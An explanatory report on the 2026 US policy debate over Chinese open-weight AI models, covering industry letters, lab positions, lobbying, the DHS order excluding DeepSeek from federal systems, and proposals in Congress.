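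Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, replies that free software has rarely had this effect. Linux is free and does much of what Windows does, yet companies built Android and much of the cloud industry on it. He also thinks Ball contradicts himself, since customers will still pay for a frontier model that is far better than the free ones. That argument is incomplete, because even if customers pay for the best model while a lab's lead lasts, the lab has much less time to earn back its costs if a free rival arrives after three months instead of twelve.

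Stout finds a trade complaint more plausible. If China subsidises models so that its labs can give them away and ruin American competitors, that resembles dumping, the sale of exports below cost. But a company that dumps goods usually plans to raise its prices once its rivals are gone, and he doubts that a lab giving away weights could do so. The lab could try by keeping its next model closed, as Alibaba did with its largest Qwen, but the weights it had already published would limit how much it could charge, at least until they were out of date.

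### Dean Ball's prediction

Ball also predicted that the administration would not impose a ban. He expected officials instead to direct "every agency to issue soft law that creates FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt), according to *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI* (Weber and Renbarger, 2026). Soft law means guidance and warnings that are not legally binding.

A banking regulator, for example, might publish a letter asking banks to consider the risks of Chinese models. The letter wouldn't forbid anything, but a bank using Qwen would know that an examiner could ask about it, and somebody would have to write and sign a justification. If the regulators of hospitals, insurers and power companies sent similar letters, software suppliers would get the same question from all their customers and might drop the models to avoid the trouble. Since none of the letters would be an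 order, a company would have little to challenge in court.

David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, suspected Ball of promoting regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are meant to control. He called "the weaponization of regulatory uncertainty" unacceptable. Ball then wrote on X that he was not recommending such discouragement, which he called "ill-justified", according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). His original wording had invited the misunderstanding because it sounded more like advice than a forecast. He had called the approach the administration's "best strategy" and written of a "happy middle ground" between too little regulatory risk and too much.

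Ball had pointed out that the Pentagon and other agencies already barred their employees from using Chinese AI, and that regulated companies had taken this as a signal to avoid it too. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, called Ball the AI industry's "supreme village idiot" and answered that this had happened through a "democratic process", not a "Deep State scheme". Michael was partly right, because Congress had restricted DeepSeek on federal and defence networks in 2025. But Ball's point was about the effect on private companies, which is the same whether Congress or an agency makes the rule.

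Ball's forecast looked more likely to be right by November. Three people told Reuters that officials were considering making American companies disclose on their websites that they used Chinese models. According to the report, which ChinaTechNews carried as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), the aim was to discourage use without restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

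### The case against restriction

Sacks twice argued that the government should regulate less in response to Kimi K3, though he took a rather different view of the model each time. On 17 July he called its results "concerning" and said that America was losing ground because it was "tying itself in knots" with data-centre bans and proposals for the government to approve models in advance, Axios reported. On 23 July he wrote that the "Kimi Panic needs to stop" because American models were still ahead.

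His charge of regulatory capture does not depend on how good K3 is. He described the leading closed labs as "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue". Their warnings about Chinese models could justify rules that would remove some of their cheapest competitors, and American customers would pay higher prices.

Startups argued against restrictions from the customer's point of view in a letter dated 22 July. The Little Tech Association, a new trade group, sent it to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios on behalf of 179 startups and investors, including Y Combinator, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. The letter, as quoted by the Atlantic Council, said that cutting off Chinese models would "function as a tax on intelligence". Only Americans would bear this burden. A startup in Berlin could keep building with K3, while its competitor in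 Boston would have to pay for a more expensive model or use a weaker one.

Two days later, larger companies published a second letter. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights spread AI to businesses that could never train a model, keep prices down and save customers from being tied to one supplier. It admits that nobody can withdraw weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it says that because attackers already use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability that they can run and adapt themselves. It adds that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure".

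The letter began with 25 signatories. Willison (2026) counted 235 on 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*, and the total later passed 270. The table shows when some of the main companies signed, based partly on Microsoft's August copy of the letter (2026).

| When they signed the 24 July letter | Companies |
|---|---|
| At publication | Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Y Combinator |
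| The following weekend | Google, OpenAI |
| By 2 August | Amazon |
| By the August copy; exact date unclear | SpaceX, DoorDash, Coinbase |
| Not on the August copy | Anthropic, Airbnb, Anysphere |

People soon confused the two letters. Just Security wrote that OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon had joined the startups' letter from 179 companies, but they had signed the 24 July letter. That letter never mentions China. It opposes "premature restrictions on open models" in general, so a company could sign it and still want limits on Kimi or GLM. Only the startups' letter plainly defended access to foreign models.

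Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, defended Chinese models by name. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reported him saying that American companies should not be afraid to use "excellent" ones. He told Axios that there was "no scenario where China runs US companies off the road", and he shared the 24 July letter in his first post on X. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in the Financial Times that a ban would not work and that American companies should look for their own bottlenecks instead. Il Foglio's *Zuckerberg vs Amodei* (2026) noted that Meta had just released a closed model, citing security.

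### OpenAI and Anthropic, in public and in private

Dario Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website on 27 July that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a "public good".

Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for war or repression. He thinks this risk does not depend on whether American businesses use Chinese models, and that the most dangerous model might be one that China's army never publishes. He also fears that someone will use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. He thinks open weights may raise this risk, but that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not lower it, "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

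He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory pre-release safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He declined to sign the 24 July letter mainly because he doubted that wide access to powerful models helps defenders more than attackers.

This position could still allow restrictions. In June, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that failed independent tests. Amodei did not explain what would happen if Moonshot refused to submit a model for testing, but a strict version of that proposal might prevent American hosts from offering it. He also wanted unspecified "policy interventions" against distillation, which could include sanctions on Moonshot. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) accuses the company, later in its headline, of wanting to ban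 "everything that makes them good".

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that advances in Chinese open-weight models "are not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a "coherent national framework" to evaluate new models quickly. The company did not explain how the framework would treat a Chinese model. In June it had called for mandatory security evaluations under government oversight. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune. OpenAI signed the industry letter a few days later.

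The New York Times gave a different account of what the two companies were doing in private. Its article, which appeared in The Indian Express as *Silicon Valley splits over closing the borders to Chinese AI*, cited five people who said that both had lobbied regulators by "raising concerns" about Chinese open models. Three people said that executives of both companies, and some of their investors, were trying to persuade regulators to increase restrictions on the models.

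Neither company's public statements directly contradict the Times report, because both openly supported compulsory testing, which is a restriction but not a ban. The Times did not report which measures each company had asked for, or separate what executives said from what investors said. Its report makes OpenAI's signature on the letter less informative, since the company could oppose limits on open weights in general while lobbying for limits on its Chinese competitors.

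### Testing every capable model

Just Security, which doesn't sell AI models, also supported compulsory testing. It proposed that any capable model, American or Chinese, should have to pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control before anyone could offer it in the United States. Under its plan, the government could withdraw a model that later proved dangerous. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested giving the testing to an industry body under government supervision, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

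A rule of this kind would be fairer than a ban based on nationality and would target the risks themselves. Moonshot would not have to cooperate, because CAISI can download and test published weights, as it did with GLM-5.2. But by then everyone else can download them too. If the model failed the tests, the government could order American hosts to drop it, but it would face the same enforcement problem as with a ban. Testing before publication would avoid this problem but would require the developer's consent, and Amodei concedes that an effective system would need China's agreement.

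On 4 August, officials told AI companies that the Trump administration's voluntary testing scheme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

### Why officials stepped back

In early August, the New York Times described how close the administration had come to restricting Chinese models. The Decoder's summary of the article names Bessent, Lutnick and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, as the senior officials in the debate. They discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist, a ban on cloud dealings, new Commerce Department rules and limits on the models that federal agencies could use. According to another summary, UDN's *陸AI急起直追 白宮對策從禁限轉競爭*, the group at first favoured a large intervention. After protests from Silicon Valley, it turned to making American models more competitive, though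 the policy was not final.

The Times presents lobbying as the main reason, and the timing fits. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta had prepared their case in private calls and messages before making it publicly. But the public protest can't explain everything, because by 25 July, a day after the letter, four people had already told the Times that officials were more likely to deal with Chinese models one at a time than to ban them all. Industry sources also have a reason to credit their own campaign.

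Officials' commitment to light regulation probably made them easier to persuade. WIRED described Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as among the officials taking a harder line on Chinese labs, yet in August he said that a regulatory regime for AI safety would "strangle growth" and be obsolete within 48 hours. The commitment had limits, since the administration had forced Anthropic's best models offline for nearly three weeks in June.

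The third explanation is diplomacy. Xi Jinping was due to visit Washington in September, and industry officials told the Times that they expected no hard measures before then. Bessent, the loudest critic of Chinese distillation, was also in charge of trade relations with China, so he would have had to manage the consequences of any sanctions himself. The trade truce had already stopped new Entity List entries before K3 existed, when no industry campaign was under way. According to Reuters, officials were still looking in November for a measure that would not anger Beijing.

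Lobbying therefore seems the best explanation for why officials changed course in late July. They were still avoiding hard measures months later, probably because of diplomacy. It is harder to tell how much Sacks or the preference for light regulation contributed, because the people who spoke to reporters did not say what persuaded Wiles, who usually made the final decision.

### The response from China

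China's commerce ministry rejected the American accusations of distillation on 27 July and threatened countermeasures, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). The threat gave the administration reason to expect retaliation if it imposed sanctions.

Chinese commentators treated the reported ban as a sign of weakness. Ma Jihua, a technology analyst, told Global Times that American companies' use of Chinese models was "a natural market choice" and that Washington feared losing its monopoly. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, said restrictions would be hard to enforce because China's AI did not depend entirely on American computing and because American companies also benefited from Chinese models. Zhou's first reason is about whether the United States can slow China's labs, and has little to do with whether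 it can stop American companies from using Chinese models such as K3.

China tightly controls its own AI market, even though it presents itself as the champion of open AI. Just Security points out that any developer, Chinese or foreign, must pass the internet regulator's content checks before offering a model to the public in China. So China would find it hard to condemn an American testing requirement on principle.

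### How much do commercial interests matter?

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that most positions matched the companies' business models. Nvidia sells chips, and cheap models increase demand for chips. Replit and DoorDash buy access to models and want low prices. Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God* found that every company that signed the letter either made open-weight models or sold something that goes with them. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and both were preparing to go public. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the Times the dispute was a "cage fight" mostly about money, with security added on.

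A party's stake in the outcome is a good reason to distrust claims that only that party can check, such as Anthropic's count of Moonshot's requests or Y Combinator's survey of its own founders, but a poor reason to reject an argument that anyone can check. Foreign hackers would ignore an American ban whether or not Nvidia profits from saying so. Amodei makes the same argument even though a ban would probably bring Anthropic customers. That makes the argument only slightly more credible, because he was under heavy public pressure when he wrote it. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described his company as the only frontier lab that had refused to sign.

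Amodei and the letter disagree mainly about whether powerful open models help defenders or attackers more, and knowing each side's interests doesn't help answer that question. The answer may depend on the kind of attack. The letter's example is software, where a defender who finds a flaw first can often fix it within days. Amodei's is biology, where he thinks a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years. Both could be right. If so, a model's results on biological tests would be a better reason to restrict it than its country of origin.

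## What has the government done since July 2026?

The government's only known new restrictions on Chinese models since July are orders that remove DeepSeek's products from federal systems. Businesses and individuals can still use any Chinese model, including DeepSeek's. Reuters wrote on 20 November that officials had "stopped short of restricting or taking punitive action against Chinese AI companies" (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*).

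| Date | Measure | Status | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July (public from 19 October) | Homeland Security order against DeepSeek | Adopted | Civilian agencies and their contractors |
| Early August | Framework for reviewing new frontier models | Adopted, but voluntary | Developers of closed models that choose to take part |
| 19 October | Purchasing rules on government data in language models | Adopted | Federal contractors, whichever country's model they use |
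| Reported 5 November | Separate DeepSeek orders for defence and intelligence | Adopted | Defence and intelligence agencies and their contractors |
| June 2025 onwards | No Adversarial AI Act | Bill | Federal agencies |
| 20 November | House chairmen's 12 recommendations | Proposed | Agencies, contractors and critical infrastructure |
| November | Public disclosure of Chinese models | Under discussion | American companies |

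### The order against DeepSeek

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 on 24 July, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. Axios had reported on a possible ban four days earlier. The order took effect immediately, but the department did not make it public until 19 October, and it appeared in the Federal Register the next day. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates Mullin's letter to 26 June, but several other accounts say July.

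The order rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which Congress passed after the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told agencies to stop using Kaspersky's antivirus software. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* explains the procedure. A council of officials from several agencies investigates a supplier and recommends excluding it from purchases, removing its products from government systems, or both. The council does not publish its recommendation, but it notifies the supplier, which has 30 days to respond. The recommendation goes to three officials, who each decide for their own part of the government: the Homeland Security secretary for civilian agencies, the defence secretary for military systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The supplier can challenge an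 order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of being notified.

Officials had hardly used the law before. The first order under it came in September 2025, seven years after it passed, and applied only to intelligence agencies' use of products from Acronis, a Swiss data-protection company.

The DeepSeek order was not a reaction to Kimi K3. Because of the 30-day response period, to sign on 24 July Mullin would have needed a recommendation by about 24 June, three weeks before Moonshot launched the model. Axios' source, who had said that procurement rules were already at work, may well have known that this order was coming.

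Reports of the order give no reason for the delay in publishing it. Officials may have wanted to wait until after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 24 September, but that is a guess.

#### The reasons given

Mullin wrote that DeepSeek's models presented "multiple threat vectors". Most of his reasons concern DeepSeek's own service, which stores data in China, collects personal details when someone opens an account, and may track users' devices. An employee who pastes a draft contract into the chatbot could be sending it to the Chinese government, which could combine it with public data to learn about American officials or programmes.

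These are good reasons to keep the app off government computers, but they don't apply to a copy of DeepSeek running on an agency's own server. TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* quotes the department giving a reason that would apply: the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". But the evidence cited for this was research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is separate software from the model weights. The department also warned that the models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content, which is true of American models too.

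The weak evidence about model weights matters less here than it would for a general ban, because the government can be as cautious as it likes about its own software and has plenty of other models to choose from.

#### "Developed using DeepSeek implementations"

The order bars agencies from buying anything from DeepSeek or its affiliates and requires them to keep those companies' products off approved lists and government shopping sites. Agencies must also remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) points out that the removal requirement, unlike the purchasing ban, also covers other companies' products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations".

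The Justice Department would have to remove a contract-review tool that uses a fine-tuned DeepSeek model, even if the tool came from a Texas company and ran on an American server, and DeepSeek never saw the contracts. Most accounts quote the purchase ban in wording that does not mention such tools, but *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the ban as covering them too. The difference probably has little practical effect, since an agency would not buy a tool it had to remove at once.

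The scope of "developed using" is less clear. It surely includes a model made by fine-tuning DeepSeek's weights, and it might include one trained partly on DeepSeek's answers. ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* takes the phrase to cover any technology built with the help of the company's models. On that reading, an ordinary payroll program would be covered if one of its programmers had used DeepSeek to write a few functions, and the supplier might have no record of it. Gabrielle Hempel, a strategist at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that the wording raised "significant questions about software provenance". An AI bill of materials would help with fine-tuned models, but it would not normally list every tool a programmer used.

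#### What contractors have to do

Many federal contracts contain a standard clause on FASCSA orders. Under it, a contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it has supplied DeepSeek products to a civilian agency or used them on a contract, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). The inquiry must cover subcontractors and products built with DeepSeek. If the contractor finds any, it has three business days to report them.

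The three days run from the discovery, so a company that finds DeepSeek in a subcontractor's software on a Monday has to report it by Thursday. It also can't use DeepSeek in future work for civilian agencies. The clause doesn't cover work for private customers, so a consulting company could continue using DeepSeek for a supermarket chain while keeping it away from the Treasury's documents. But it would have to maintain two sets of tools and make sure employees never confused them.

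Contractors also have to check the government's website for new orders at least every three months, according to Mondaq's *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains*. If the government excluded Moonshot next, a contractor that had replaced DeepSeek with Moonshot's Kimi would have to replace its model again.

#### Exceptions

An agency can ask DHS to exempt it from the order, waive part of it or allow more time. The agency has to identify the product, explain why it needs the product (for example, because an essential function depends on it) and describe how it would reduce the risk. The civilian cybersecurity agency CISA decides each request in writing.

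ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that agencies had 60 days from the signing of the order to apply. That period ended on 22 September, almost four weeks before the order became public, so a supplier that first heard of the order in October was too late to persuade its agency to apply, unless DHS accepts late requests. CyberScoop instead describes the 60 days as the advance notice an agency must give.

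CAISI, as part of a civilian department, may have needed an exception itself to go on testing DeepSeek's models.

### Defence, intelligence and earlier bans

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own DeepSeek orders. These appear only as entries in a spreadsheet on a government purchasing website and give no reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). They are also narrower than the civilian order, which is the only one that extends to products developed using DeepSeek. The contract-review tool that the Justice Department had to remove might therefore still be allowed at the Pentagon, unless another rule excluded it.

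Congress restricted DeepSeek on intelligence systems in late 2025, TechRadar reports. The defence policy act approved that December also added prohibitions on acquiring certain foreign AI, according to WilmerHale's *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity* (2025).

Individual federal agencies had acted much earlier. The Pentagon's network agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, eight days after R1's release, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred it from government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. States soon followed, starting with Texas. New York banned DeepSeek's app from state devices and networks on 10 February, and Virginia issued a ban the next day that also applied to contract employees, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments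 Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Tennessee later imposed restrictions too.

So the civilian order probably removed few DeepSeek apps from government computers. But it set a common rule for all civilian agencies, imposed a duty on their contractors and greatly widened the definition of a DeepSeek product.

### The August framework and other rules

In early August, the administration gave AI companies its framework for frontier models. Developers can submit closed models before release for government review under agreed security terms. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, but Axios reported that the text explicitly rules out interpreting it to restrict open models after their release.

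That did not affect Kimi K3 or Qwen. Z.ai also did not have to pass an American review when it released GLM-5.3 later that month. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the framework could give Chinese developers a boost. It would probably be small, because American companies can also decline to take part, though those that want federal contracts may not feel free to refuse.

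The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, added rules on 19 October about government data that passes through language models. Contractors and subcontractors may not train models on the data, use it for advertising or sell it. The rules apply to models from any country, but they would make Moonshot's API a poor choice for government work because a contractor would find it very hard to prove what happened to the data in Beijing. An American company hosting Moonshot's Kimi model could comply more easily.

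Officials were more willing to restrict Chinese hardware than Chinese AI models. The Straits Times reports that the Federal Communications Commission banned imports of new models of Chinese drones and consumer routers, and voted in July to bar the sale of devices containing key parts from Chinese companies it considers security risks. In November, the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced AI chips remotely through overseas data centres, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. That rule could slow the development of future Chinese models, but it does not restrict Americans' use of existing ones. The government took these steps despite its wish to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

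### What Congress and officials have proposed

The widest proposals came from Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees that investigated the use of Chinese models. Their report of 20 November made 12 recommendations, none of which has legal force. The main ones, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, were to:

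- ban all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts
- remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
- stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on them

The first recommendation would extend the approach taken with DeepSeek to every Chinese developer. It would also affect the government's own use of Chinese models. Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. The DeepSeek order does not prevent this. Thomson Reuters, which owns Reuters, uses a heavily retrained version of Qwen on its own systems. If the company used the model in work for a federal agency, it would have to replace the model.

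Only the second recommendation would clearly restrict companies that don't work for the government. The United States treats banking as critical infrastructure, so a bank might have to remove its downloaded copy of Kimi K3 from payments or fraud detection. It might be able to keep the model for summarising meetings, depending on how "sensitive" is defined. Congress would probably have to pass a law to impose this restriction, since FASCSA covers only government purchases and systems.

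The chairmen also wanted to give companies an alternative to Chinese models. Mint reports that they proposed a national programme for American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. Such access would amount to permitted distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no obvious commercial reason to agree, would have to let other developers train on their models' answers, presumably for a fee, and those developers would then release the resulting models for free.

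A ban across federal agencies has been before Congress since June 2025, when Representatives Ritchie Torres and Darin LaHood and Senators Rick Scott and Gary Peters introduced the bipartisan No Adversarial AI Act, according to AP's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025). The bill would cover AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Officials would keep a public list of banned products, and agencies could get exceptions for purposes such as research, training and national security, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. Contractors would find a list easier to follow than a series of orders against individual companies, and the research exception would protect work like CAISI's.

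Moolenaar backed the idea from the start and was still asking for a federal ban 17 months later, which implies that the bill had not become law. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office have also discussed the disclosure requirement for companies that use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. Moolenaar welcomed the idea.

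### Have companies changed course?

The clearest sign of a change is Cursor's plan to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, though a plan to explore is a weak commitment. Cursor also has a good commercial reason to leave Kimi anyway, because SpaceX, which completed its purchase of Cursor in August, develops the competing Grok models, which Cursor has helped to train. SpaceX is also a large government contractor, so a future rule on federal contracts would matter more to it than to most software companies.

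Airbnb does not seem to have changed much. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reported that Airbnb said in July that its AI ran overwhelmingly on American models, with a limited number of Chinese ones used through approved American providers. It gave Reuters almost the same answer in November. Airbnb did not promise to stop using Qwen, but it was evidently keen to make that use sound small, which suggests that public pressure has made Chinese models embarrassing.

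Usage figures also make a sudden, general move away from Chinese models unlikely. Reuters reported that the three most popular models on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese, though that ranking would not show whether a few large American companies had switched.

None of this evidence covers companies that decided not to start using Chinese models. If a bank's lawyers rejected Qwen in August, the bank would have had no reason to announce it, and its usage would have been zero before and after. Such discouragement could be the main effect of the government's actions, but it is almost impossible to measure.

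### Is this the "slower and more durable" restriction?

In July, Axios' source described a gradual effort combining procurement rules, threats of Entity List entries and public pressure on companies. All three existed by November, but some had advanced further than others.

The government has gone furthest in procurement. The DeepSeek order is durable in the way the source described, since DHS will review it every year and it applies to suppliers through their contracts. But it names only one developer, and contractors can still use Kimi, Qwen or GLM. The government has made no additions to the Entity List since October 2025, so listing remains a threat. The security agencies' September advisory on distillation and the House investigation added to public pressure. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026)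 announced on 31 July that the committees were continuing the investigation after their first letters. Cursor is the only company known to have considered changing models in response.

That is too little to call a de facto ban, and it doesn't prove that the administration was following a single plan. The council must have recommended the DeepSeek order before K3 existed, and the House chairmen do not work for the president. Chan and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, neither in government, had both said in July that procurement rules and publishing security findings would be more workable than a ban. Officials may simply have arrived at the same options because the stronger ones were legally difficult or likely to anger industry and Beijing.

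The existing law would let the government go much further without Congress. The council could recommend excluding Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai one at a time, and each order would add to the list of models contractors had to avoid. The council does not publish its recommendations, and the DeepSeek order stayed out of public view for almost three months, so outsiders might not know that another order was coming or that Mullin had already signed one.
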